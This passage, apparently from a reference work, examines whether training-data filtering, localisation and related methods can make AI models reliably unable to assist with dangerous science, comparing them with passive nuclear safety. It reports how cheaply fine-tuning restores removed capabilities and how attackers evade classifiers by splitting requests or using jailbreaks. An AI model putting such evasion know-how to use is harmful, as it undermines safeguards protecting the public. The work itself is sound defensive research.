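
- The weight in the part reserved for virology changes by 1 × 0.002 = 0.002.
- The weight outside it changes by 0 × 0.002 = 0, so it learns nothing from the article.

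After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues tried an improved version on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. After they deleted those parts, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data with the same general ability. With this method, the model learned general knowledge about 5% more slowly.

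Localisation's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates mislabelled text. Shilov and colleagues showed this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of deleting its Spanish afterwards. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the rest was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The reserved part had already become good at Spanish, so the unlabelled stories mostly adjusted that part too, whereas text that a filter misses trains the whole model.

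Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects by adding four small modules to every layer of a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting a module removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data would have, with almost no loss of general ability.

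With only half of the training data labelled, localisation did much better than filtering. After deletion, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. A model 60% of the way through training may still contain quite a lot of knowledge about those subjects, though some of its remaining ability to predict the text is general skill with language.

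A model with a deleted module has still been trained on text about the module's subject, unlike a model trained on perfectly filtered data. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, text on the four subjects updated the shared weights about half the time, because a module learns less well when the weights around it can't adapt. The developer therefore has to test how much knowledge ended up outside the module.

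Localisation has other limits. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, not whether the models could complete dangerous tasks. They do not know whether later fine-tuning, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant, would strengthen or weaken the separation. Some dangerous knowledge may also overlap so much with ordinary science that no method can separate the two. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

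### Models that handle only one kind of data

A developer can leave much more than one subject out of a model's training data. In October 2026 Sarah Edwards, a British MP, asked the UK AI Security Institute why models have to be trained on "everything in the world" if the public sector needs them for specific tasks. A reader quoted the exchange while discussing O'Brien (2026) with Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*.

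Protein language models are an example of what Edwards had in mind. They learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text, and they make predictions about the sequences they are given. Their training data contains no sentences or computer code, so they cannot explain a laboratory method, write a convincing email or break into a network, and developers don't need to filter out material about hacking.

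A narrow model can still be dangerous in its own field. Specialised biological models might help someone design a hazardous pathogen, and developers usually release them with public weights, so some developers filter the training data for these models too. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exclusion made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins.

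Maiwald and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind of filtering. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and removed various sets of viral proteins from the data. The widest filter removed all of them and their close relatives. They then compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size on three tasks:

- Filling in hidden parts of a protein sequence. Filtered models of every size were worse at this for viral proteins.
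- Predicting the effects of mutations. Only the models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters got significantly worse.
- Predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch. Models with 150 million parameters or more got worse.

Results for non-viral proteins barely changed on the first two tasks, and on the third they improved slightly at some sizes.

The filter mattered more in larger models, as it had for language. Unfiltered models' scores for predicting viral mutations rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with experiments. When viral proteins were filtered out of the training data, scores rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

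The loss varied widely between viruses. Among viral families with enough test sequences, one accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's loss on the first task. For mutations, it was the only family where Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any loss. The unfiltered models had performed best on that family, so their performance had the furthest to fall there. An average drop on viral proteins therefore doesn't show that a model is worse at any particular dangerous virus.

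The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes. They also measured prediction, which does not translate directly into the ability to cause harm.

### How much it takes to restore a capability

Tamper resistance is how much money, data and skill it takes to restore a capability that a developer removed. Three studies compared filtering or localisation with a method applied after training:

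| Study | Parameters | Method | Further training needed, compared with the later method |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Document filtering | 6.5 to 7 times as much |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Localisation | 7 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Document filtering | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Token filtering with placeholders | 13 times |
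| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Document filtering | More than 10 times |

In Shilov and colleagues' test, for example, the model that had undergone unlearning regained its knowledge of biology after 13 million tokens of further training, while the model with localised knowledge took 92 million.

Document filtering was barely better than unlearning in Rathi and Radford's test but far better in the other two. This may be partly because the teams filtered with different strictness. Rathi and Radford set their filter to balance missing target documents against losing harmless ones, while O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much. The studies also compared filtering with different methods, which in O'Brien and colleagues' case was circuit breaking. Whether filtering resists tampering therefore depends on which filter the developer used and how strict it was.

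Initial test scores predict tamper resistance poorly. Rathi and Radford's unlearned model was at first much worse at medical text than their filtered models, yet it recovered fastest. Circuit breaking can fail even without an attacker. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary text unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while filtering remained as effective as before.

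O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, a longer attack than any they found in comparable earlier work. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one.

This attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. Maiwald and colleagues estimate the cost of a single run at about $50 and conclude that someone could reverse the filter for less than $100. The real cost may be higher because the model had not fully recovered by the end, but an attacker who can pay for 10,000 steps can probably pay for several times as many.

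O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find suitable text harder to get than computing power. The research collection and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data. Getting data is much less of an obstacle for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of the lost performance in their protein models. The most expensive recovery, in the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79. Recovery made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins. Fine-tuning on material that the filter had allowed also restored part of one lost ability, so an attacker might be able to partly recover it without the data the filter removed.

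Evo 2's developers removed data on some viruses from its training set. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, reports that a version with 7 billion parameters regained performance on those viruses after less than an hour of fine-tuning on a single chip. Some useful signals were present in the model's internal activity even before fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues add that Evo 2's predictions are too unreliable for anyone to weaponise easily, since their match with experiments was only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

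### Do larger models cost more to restore?

Maiwald and colleagues found that recovering the missing capability through fine-tuning took more computing as their models grew. Larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning but had further to catch up. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training, which Maiwald and colleagues describe as contrary to their own result.

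The two studies measured different things, so they may conflict less than they seem to. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, as developers normally do. Suppose a small model trains on 2 billion tokens and recovers after 100 million, or 5%, while a larger one trains on 40 billion and recovers after 800 million, or 2%. The share has fallen, but the attacker needs eight times as much text and more computing for each token. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share could fall only if recovery took fewer tokens.

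Roland and colleagues used a third measure, which was how much capability each model regained from the same small amount of recovery training, about half a million tokens. Larger models regained less. This is consistent with larger models needing more training to recover, but we would also expect it simply because half a million tokens is a smaller fraction of a large model's training. None of the three studies shows that full recovery takes less training in absolute terms as models grow.

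Even if the cost of restoration rises with model size, it may not stop a determined attacker. The 3-billion-parameter protein model cost three to six times as much to restore as the 650-million-parameter one, roughly in proportion to its size. If that pattern continued, a model 100 times larger would cost at most about $8,000 to restore. This is a long extrapolation from protein models, and a language model might behave differently. But the cost would have to grow much faster than this for computing to become the main obstacle for a well-funded group.

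### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

An attacker may not need to restore the knowledge that was filtered out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did badly without the passage, but with it they did about as well as the unfiltered model, since they could still read and reason. A model connected to a search engine can find such passages itself.

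Circuit breaking helped by making models worse at using biological text in the prompt. Adding it to a filtered model protected against several attacks better than either method alone. But no combination of defenses held up when attackers fine-tuned the model and then supplied the relevant passage with their questions.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down this weakness, arguing that someone who could give a model the right documents could also read them without its help. O'Brien has since changed position and worries that the paper was too optimistic. Models mostly answered questions then, but by autumn 2026 they could carry out long projects, and O'Brien, who knows how to program, was getting "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that ran experiments. A person who already has the relevant papers might likewise get a great deal of help from a model that can apply them.

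O'Brien still thinks filtering succeeds at preventing a model from learning a dangerous subject, but calls it insufficient for open-weight models. A robust solution would also have to stop the model from learning the subject later and from reasoning about it when a user supplies the information. Nobody yet knows how to do this, and O'Brien thinks the difficulty is scientific rather than a matter of scaling up known methods.

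The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for users it trusts.

### Filtering near the frontier

The largest language model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, and its creators say it is weaker than other open models of its size. There is much less public evidence about filtering in leading models, although several companies use it. OpenAI says in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model that it filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering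 gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had judged whether the filtering worked.

The Chinese company Moonshot says it filtered the training data for its 2026 model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit the model's hacking ability. O'Brien considers the results on Moonshot's private tests weak. O'Brien also describes the model as close to Anthropic's Fable on benchmarks, but another participant in the discussion disputed this comparison.

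Anthropic decided against relying on filtering training data to address the risk of chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse there, said that removing only the most specific information had a relatively small effect on the models' abilities. Broader filtering gave mixed results and would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools.

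Wei did not publish the experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the filters were or whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, as O'Brien and colleagues did in one of their models. Anthropic instead uses classifiers to screen what users ask and what its models answer, but these would not protect a model that anyone could download.

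## Does designed inability rest on anything like a physical law?

The filtering experiments measured what particular models lost and how hard it was to restore. Nuclear engineers can usually claim more for a passive cooling system, because they know why it works. Westinghouse could apply test results from the AP600 to the larger AP1000 partly because gravity acts the same way in both. To reason this way, an AI developer needs to know whether anything about a model's ignorance is as dependable as gravity.

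### What a passive-safety claim depends on

According to the IAEA, passive equipment relies on natural laws, material properties and stored energy. For a tank of cooling water above a reactor, the law is gravity. Engineers can measure the properties that determine how fast the water flows, such as its density and the friction in the pipes. The tank's position above the reactor is part of the design, so a power cut or a forgetful operator cannot change it.

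A model trained without a dangerous subject has a rough counterpart for each:

| | Gravity-fed cooling | Model trained without a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Water flows downhill | Nobody can reliably guess information they have no evidence about |
| Measurements | Density of water, friction in pipes | What the training data contained and what follows from it |
| Fixed design | The tank stays above the reactor | The weights stay the same unless someone retrains the model |

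The law about guessing is at least as firm as gravity, but the measurements are much harder. An engineer can weigh a litre of water, while a developer has to search trillions of words of training data and judge what a capable reader could infer from them. The design is also easier to alter, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, although ordinary use does not.

The IAEA uses the term "transparent safety" for safety that is obvious or easy to understand, usually because the design is simple. A raised tank comes close to this, but a filtered model does not, because nobody can look at its weights and tell what it hasn't learned.

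### The information bound

The best argument that designed inability can rest on a law is that a model cannot state something it never received and cannot work out. Suppose a bank makes a secret key by tossing a coin 100 times. Each toss has two possible results, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible keys, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Nothing in the model's training data depends on the tosses, so each guess has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right. The chance of success in k guesses is therefore at most k/2¹⁰⁰. For a billion guesses, this is:

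10⁹ ÷ (1.27 × 10³⁰) ≈ 8 × 10⁻²², or about 10⁻²¹

If those guesses took a year, success would be about a hundred trillion times less likely than the one-in-10-million accident frequency that China recommends as a check on practical elimination.

The bound applies to a model of any size and intelligence, whatever the user types. It also holds after fine-tuning, as long as the new data contains no evidence about the key.

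Limits on a model's outputs can be just as firm. A system that answers only yes or no conveys at most one bit per answer, so 20 answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰). Text carries roughly one bit per character, so conveying a 3,000-character page of instructions would take about 3,000 answers. Limits on inputs work similarly. A model that accepts only protein sequences cannot read a question about computer security.

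Limits on computation are less certain. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 40,000 years to try all 2¹⁰⁰ possible keys, but there might be a faster method than trying every key. The same is true of most problems, and mathematicians can rarely prove that no shortcut exists.

Some of these limits also come from the surrounding software rather than the model. Someone who has the weights of a yes-or-no system may be able to read the network's internal activity directly or attach a new output to the network.

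### Models that have read only old books

Researchers can study what a model can do without later knowledge by training it only on historical text. Talkie, one of the largest such models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). If no later text slipped into that data, it contains nothing about the structure of DNA, which scientists discovered in 1953. Telling a current model to behave as if its training had ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned from later text.

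Keeping later facts out of training data takes some care. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI models to convert scanned pages into text, because such models can insert contemporary facts into old documents. The standard version of another model, GPT-1900, was trained on some data from after 1900, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* page. Its developers trained a separate version without that data. A claim that a model never received some information therefore needs its own evidence.

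*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well several models predict text from before and after their cutoff dates. It uses bits per byte, the average number of binary digits needed to record each byte of text using the model's predictions. Random guessing would take 8 bits per byte. Talkie's base version needed 1.138 for earlier text and 1.605 for later text, or 41% more.

Talkie can predict much of a later document because English grammar and most facts about the world did not change in 1930. Its average performance on whole documents is therefore weak evidence of whether it could work out a particular later discovery.

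According to Simon Willison's weblog, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Einstein could not have read the theory, but he knew enough physics and mathematics to derive it.

### Dangerous knowledge is not a random key

Most dangerous knowledge resembles general relativity more than a series of coin tosses, because at least part of it follows from ordinary science. Whatever a model can infer rules out some of the possible answers, which weakens the bound. Suppose that an attacker needs a 100-bit answer and can make a billion guesses:

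| What the model can infer | Answers still possible | Highest chance of success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 2¹⁰⁰ | 8 × 10⁻²² |
| 40 of the 100 bits | 2⁶⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 70 of the 100 bits | 2³⁰ | 0.93 |

The bound weakens in the same way if many answers would work. If 2⁷⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers would work for the attacker, the highest chance of success is again 0.93. To use the bound, a developer has to know how much the model can infer and how many answers would work. Nobody has good figures for either in a subject like virology.

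Feedback helps the attacker as well. Suppose a procedure has ten steps with eight options each, which gives about a billion (8¹⁰) combinations. An attacker who learns only whether the whole procedure worked might need a billion attempts, while one who can check each step needs at most 80. Experiments often let people check one step at a time.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can work out what their training data does not state. A model fine-tuned on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones identified the city as Paris and used this to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning. Distances from three known places are enough to fix a point on a map, so the data as a whole contained the answer, but no single document did. A filter looking for documents that named the city would therefore have found nothing.

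This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) likewise found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could sometimes use facts it had learned about fictional chatbots to work out which of them had produced a piece of text, but the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reached a more sceptical conclusion. It tested the effects of putting related facts next to each other in the training text and of training models on worked examples of reasoning.

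All three studies used models that are now old, and they focused on inference from facts learned in training. A model that writes out its reasoning can recall one fact, then another, and combine them in the text it writes.

If larger models are better at this kind of inference, a filter that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The filtering experiments have so far found the opposite, with larger models losing more, but they used models that are small by current standards. Both effects could also occur together, since filtering may remove more of the facts a larger model would have memorised while the model gets better at deriving the rest.

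A filter can also miss small pieces of text that together are enough for a model to learn what the filter was meant to exclude. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of French, and Rathi and Radford recall that researchers could still get basic French out of the model.

### A proof that nobody had written

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that models can go beyond their training data. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released an internal Claude model's solution to the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved linear operation on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. The model proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample.

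*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-readable proof and ran it through three independent checking programs, all of which accepted it. The website also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem rather than an easier version about a broader class of spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

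Developers need to check such claims of novelty. Of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 14 were already in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). A developer could similarly credit a model with inferring something about a dangerous subject that it had taken from existing text.

The invariant subspace result is consistent with the information bound. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a model that has the axioms needs no more information to prove it, only enough reasoning. But many facts in biology depend on how organisms happen to have evolved, and someone has to measure them. A model may be able to prove a new theorem and still be unable to deduce the result of an experiment. Even so, a result's absence from the training data is not enough to show that a model cannot produce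 it.

### When someone supplies the missing information

A user can also give the model the information it lacks. A 100-bit key fits into 13 bytes, so one short line in a prompt can supply it. The law about guessing is still true, but it offers no protection once the model has evidence about the key.

Access to documents, a search engine or laboratory software therefore changes a model's operating state, much as fuel burnup changed the RBMK reactor's. A company that hosts its own model can decide which of these to provide, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot stop a user from connecting it to the internet.

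### Attackers do not behave like faults

People may try to restore a model's missing capability, whereas gravity acts on a reactor without intent. Engineers can estimate how often pumps fail because those failures are not deliberate. If four independent conditions each arise 1% of the time, all four coincide once in 100 million (0.01⁴). But an attacker who needs all four can create them deliberately, so the calculation no longer applies.

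Attackers are also more likely to restore a capability when more of them try. If 1,000 people try independently and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Anyone who succeeds can then share the restored model with others.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that passive plants are also open to deliberate attack, as the IAEA recognised. A saboteur cannot switch off gravity but can drain the tank. Similarly, an attacker cannot exceed the information bound but can supply the model with the missing information.

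This is a fair reply, though the two attackers have very different access. The saboteur has to get past fences and guards, and the staff would probably notice an empty tank. Someone who has downloaded a model can work on it privately for months, start again after each failure, and copy the result for almost nothing.

A developer can narrow this gap by keeping the weights on its own servers, where it controls any fine-tuning. It can also limit the number of guesses a user makes (k in the information bound) and withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

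Rathi and Radford point out that people can still easily find jailbreaks, prompts written to evade a safeguard, that get past a company's classifiers. A jailbreak should achieve less against a model that never learned the subject, because the model has little knowledge to release. Controlled access and designed inability therefore support each other. But when a developer uses both, part of the protection comes from server security and monitoring, which are active and procedural measures, and a reviewer should not attribute that part to the model's training.

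### Could scaling laws supply the theory?

Where the information bound does not apply, a developer would need another theory to predict what a model will be unable to do. Scaling laws are the most developed candidate. They are formulas, fitted to experimental results, that predict how a model's error falls as developers add data, parameters or computing power.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare scaling laws with Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases. People found those laws by measurement and explained them later. Simon and colleagues expect a similar theory of how neural networks learn and hope it will provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work". They call our current understanding "primitive" and say that developers still find most training methods by trial and error.

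A law does not need a deep explanation to be useful to an engineer. Rathi and Radford found that their models' error on medical text changed predictably with scale and that filtering made the curve less steep. Suppose that error is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05 without filtering and −0.02 with it. If a developer uses 1,000 times as much computing:

- The unfiltered model's error is multiplied by 1,000^−0.05 = 0.71, so it falls by 29%.
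- The filtered model's error is multiplied by 1,000^−0.02 = 0.87, so it falls by 13%.

As models get larger, filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones but keep improving. If this trend continues beyond the largest model tested, filtering will delay a capability but not prevent it, and a developer could use the curve to decide when to test again.

Scaling laws usually predict averages, which can conceal whether a model has learned a dangerous subject. Suppose that one byte in a million of some text concerns the subject, and that a model needs 1.4 bits for each of those bytes if it hasn't learned the subject and 1 bit if it has. The averages over the whole text differ by only 0.0000004 bits per byte. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring performance on the subject separately, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. But even a separate measurement is an average over many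 documents, and an attacker may need only a few facts.

Simon and colleagues say the emerging theory emphasises accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. A developer could use such a theory to predict roughly what filtering will achieve, but a safety claim that has to hold against attackers depends on the worst case.

### Could interpretability supply it?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network. If they could explain everything a model computes, a developer might be able to confirm that the model had no knowledge of virology, as an inspector can confirm that a site has no chlorine.

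Researchers are a long way from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on this goal, but Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that it has proven difficult. The team now favours research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

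Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model with this skill might combine scattered hints about a forbidden subject without leaving a written trace.

Other results are more encouraging. The company Goodfire has argued that a network's individual units, or neurons, are easier to understand than researchers assumed. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its error by only 2.9%. The writer thinks at least some of this work will apply to the leading companies' models, but says nobody can be sure because those models' designs are not public.

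Understanding most of a network would not prove that it lacks dangerous knowledge. If researchers could explain 99% of a million neurons, 10,000 would remain unexplained, and the dangerous knowledge might be there. It might also depend on how several well-understood neurons work together.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a different approach that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on. ARC wants to calculate from a model's weights how often the model would do something catastrophic. Ordinary tests are bad at finding rare failures. If one answer in a million is dangerous, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of finding one. ARC's researchers therefore try never to assume that a model's unseen behaviour resembles what they have observed.

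ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple type of network more efficiently than sampling does. Its accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights, whereas training gives a language model's weights structure. ARC still needs ways to detect that structure, describe the inputs real users provide, and define mathematically what counts as a good outcome.

If ARC succeeds, developers would have failure probabilities similar to those in a nuclear safety analysis, with reasons to support them. Each estimate would still apply only to a particular set of weights and a stated range of inputs, and an attacker might change both.

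### Which inabilities come closest to a law?

Claims of designed inability are strongest for random information that the model never received, such as passwords and encryption keys, because no amount of intelligence can make up for the missing bits. An attacker who had the key could defeat the protection by giving it to the model, but would then have no need for the model. In dangerous science, by contrast, someone may have all the right papers and still need the model's help to use them.

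A model cannot confidently deduce from general principles facts that somebody has to measure, such as unpublished experimental results. It may be able to narrow down the possibilities, though, and the protection ends if anyone publishes the results or repeats the experiment.

A narrow model's inability to do tasks outside its format is also fairly close to a physical law, because teaching a protein model to write a phishing email would amount to training a new model. Inabilities within the model's own field are easier to reverse. Researchers needed few resources to restore most of the abilities that filtering had removed from a protein model.

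If a general model is trained without one scientific subject, its inability in that subject is much less like a physical law. This inability is more like a measured property of a material, which holds for the sample and conditions that engineers tested. A stronger model trained on the same filtered data may infer more of the missing knowledge, and a search engine or a week of fine-tuning may supply the rest. A lack of general skills such as planning and persuasion would be even less like a law, since a model can learn them from almost any text.

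## Can designed inability be graded by degrees, as passive safety is?

Some designed inabilities are much closer to a physical law than others, and much harder to reverse. Passive reactor systems differ in a similar way, and the IAEA sorted them into four categories according to the outside inputs and moving parts each does without. A comparable scale for AI can separate a capability the model never had from one its developer has only hidden or blocked.

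### How others sort AI safeguards

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) took four strategies from safety engineering: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Inherently safe design meant excluding a hazard from the system instead of controlling it, for instance by using models that people can interpret. Explaining a complicated model afterwards did not count, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the model's predictions. The hazard was a model being used on data unlike its training data, not a person misusing information from the model.

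More recent lists cover misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* orders safeguards from the training data outwards, based on ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. The paper compares data filtering to inherently safe design, but says filtering's value depends on whether it reduces risk reliably and demonstrably. Because filtering works better on some capabilities than on others, the paper questions whether developers can choose AI safeguards in advance by their expected effectiveness.

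The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes five types of safeguard without ranking them:

- Capability limitation keeps the model from having dangerous knowledge or abilities.
- Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse dangerous requests.
- Detection and intervention finds and stops dangerous use.
- Access control limits who can use the model and what the model can reach.
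- Ecosystem support helps governments and others defend themselves.

The Forum groups filtering and unlearning under capability limitation. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes a distinction that can separate them. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model's weights, while suppression keeps certain content out of its answers. Nobody can delete a fact from a model as they would from a database, so removal usually means training a new model without the data. Even that does not guarantee what the new model will produce, since a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him.

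None of these four works sorts safeguards by what they need in order to keep working, which is the question behind the IAEA's categories.

### A scale based on what a safeguard needs

A passive reactor system supplies its own signal, force and means of continuing to operate. The matching questions for an AI safeguard are what must happen each time someone makes a dangerous request, and what must stay true for the protection to last. The answers suggest five grades. This scale is original to this reference and is not a published standard.

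| Grade | What happens at a dangerous request | The protection lasts as long as |
|---|---|---|
| Inexpressible | The model cannot take in the request or express the help | Nobody gives the model a new format and trains it to use it |
| Never learned | The model lacks the knowledge | Nobody supplies the knowledge, and the model cannot work it out |
| Deleted | The model no longer has the knowledge | The same holds, and too little knowledge remained outside the deleted part |
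| Suppressed | Something inside the model holds the knowledge back | No prompt or further training disturbs that mechanism |
| Blocked | Separate software stops the request or the answer | The software runs every time, keeps up with new attacks, and nobody can reach the model without it |

The top three grades need no mechanism to act when the request arrives. They resemble the metal cladding around reactor fuel, which protects people just by being there. Suppression is more like a relief valve, which has to act but needs nothing from outside. Blocking is active safety, since the blocking software needs power, a working connection and people to update it.

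The comparison with reactors is imperfect because the IAEA treated sabotage separately, while most of the conditions in the right-hand column concern what an attacker might do.

### Placing five models on the scale

A chess network earns the top grade, **inexpressible**, because it can output only moves, cannot read a request, and has learned nothing but chess. It takes in a board position and scores the possible moves. If it identifies each move by its starting and finishing squares, it has 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible outputs, none of which is a sentence. Narrow outputs alone would not be enough. Since 4,096 is 2¹², a chatbot forced to answer in chess moves could convey 12 bits with each one and spell out a page of instructions in about 250 moves, compared with about 3,000 yes-or-no answers. Someone who attached a text output to the chess network would still have to teach it language and biology.

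A filtered language model would answer a question about virology if it had the knowledge, but it never learned the material that was filtered out. The size of this gap depends on how much the filter caught and how much the model can infer from the remaining data. No mechanism has to recognise the question, and fine-tuning on unrelated text does not supply the missing knowledge.

A model whose localised knowledge has been removed is graded "deleted". It trained on the dangerous subject, unlike a perfectly filtered model, so the developer also has to show that the knowledge left outside the deleted part is too little to be dangerous.

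Later training could also blur the separation between the removable part and the rest, a question that Roland and colleagues left open. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence from a different method. It concerns mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts and use only a few for each token. The researchers moved hazardous knowledge into chosen experts, then fine-tuned all the model's parameters on 250 million tokens. Removing the chosen experts still lowered scores on a test of hazardous knowledge by 11.1 to 38.9 percentage points and mildly reduced general ability. In a check on one model, removing the same number of other experts left the knowledge in place, so general damage does not explain the drop.

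Despite its name, an unlearned model belongs in the "suppressed" grade. O'Brien and colleagues undid circuit breaking by training the models on text unrelated to biology. That text could hardly have taught them the missing biology, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights. An unlearning method that erased the knowledge would belong in the "deleted" grade. Refusal training also belongs in the "suppressed" grade, although the Forum lists it separately from unlearning.

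**A capable model behind a classifier is blocked.** The model has the knowledge, and the classifier has to catch each attempt to get at it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can get past some classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Developers also generally have to retrain probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) for every new version of the model, so this kind of protection takes continuing work even if nobody attacks it.

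### Deleted or only switched off

The method that Roland and colleagues developed can earn either of two grades, depending on how a company uses it. Each layer of their model adds together the outputs of a general part and several modules, and multiplies each module's output by 1 or 0. With a single virology module, the sum is:

layer output = general part + m × virology module

Setting m to 0 switches the virology off, and deleting the module from the released copy removes the knowledge from that copy. But a company could keep one complete model on its servers and set m to 1 for approved laboratories and 0 for everyone else. The virology would still be there, and one wrong account setting could switch it on. This protection belongs in the "blocked" grade because it would depend on outside software that checks who the user is.

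Companies have a reason to prefer the weaker arrangement, because running one model for all users is cheaper than running a separate one for each group. The same choice arises with removable experts, which store the hazardous knowledge, so a thief who copied the complete model would get that knowledge along with the rest.

### One model can have several grades

Safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, as John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). A grade also needs a context. It applies to a particular model, a particular hazard and a particular setting, and changing any of the three can change the grade:

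| Model | Hazard | Setting | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model filtered for virology | Explaining dangerous virology | Downloaded, no tools | Never learned |
| Same | Same | Web search with screened results | Blocked |
| Same | Same | Unrestricted web search | None |
| Same | Writing malicious code | Downloaded, no tools | None |
| Protein model trained without viral proteins | Writing phishing emails | Downloaded | Inexpressible |
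| Same | Predicting the effects of viral mutations | Downloaded | Never learned |
| Capable model behind a classifier | Explaining dangerous virology | Company's servers | Blocked |
| Same | Same | Stolen weights | None |

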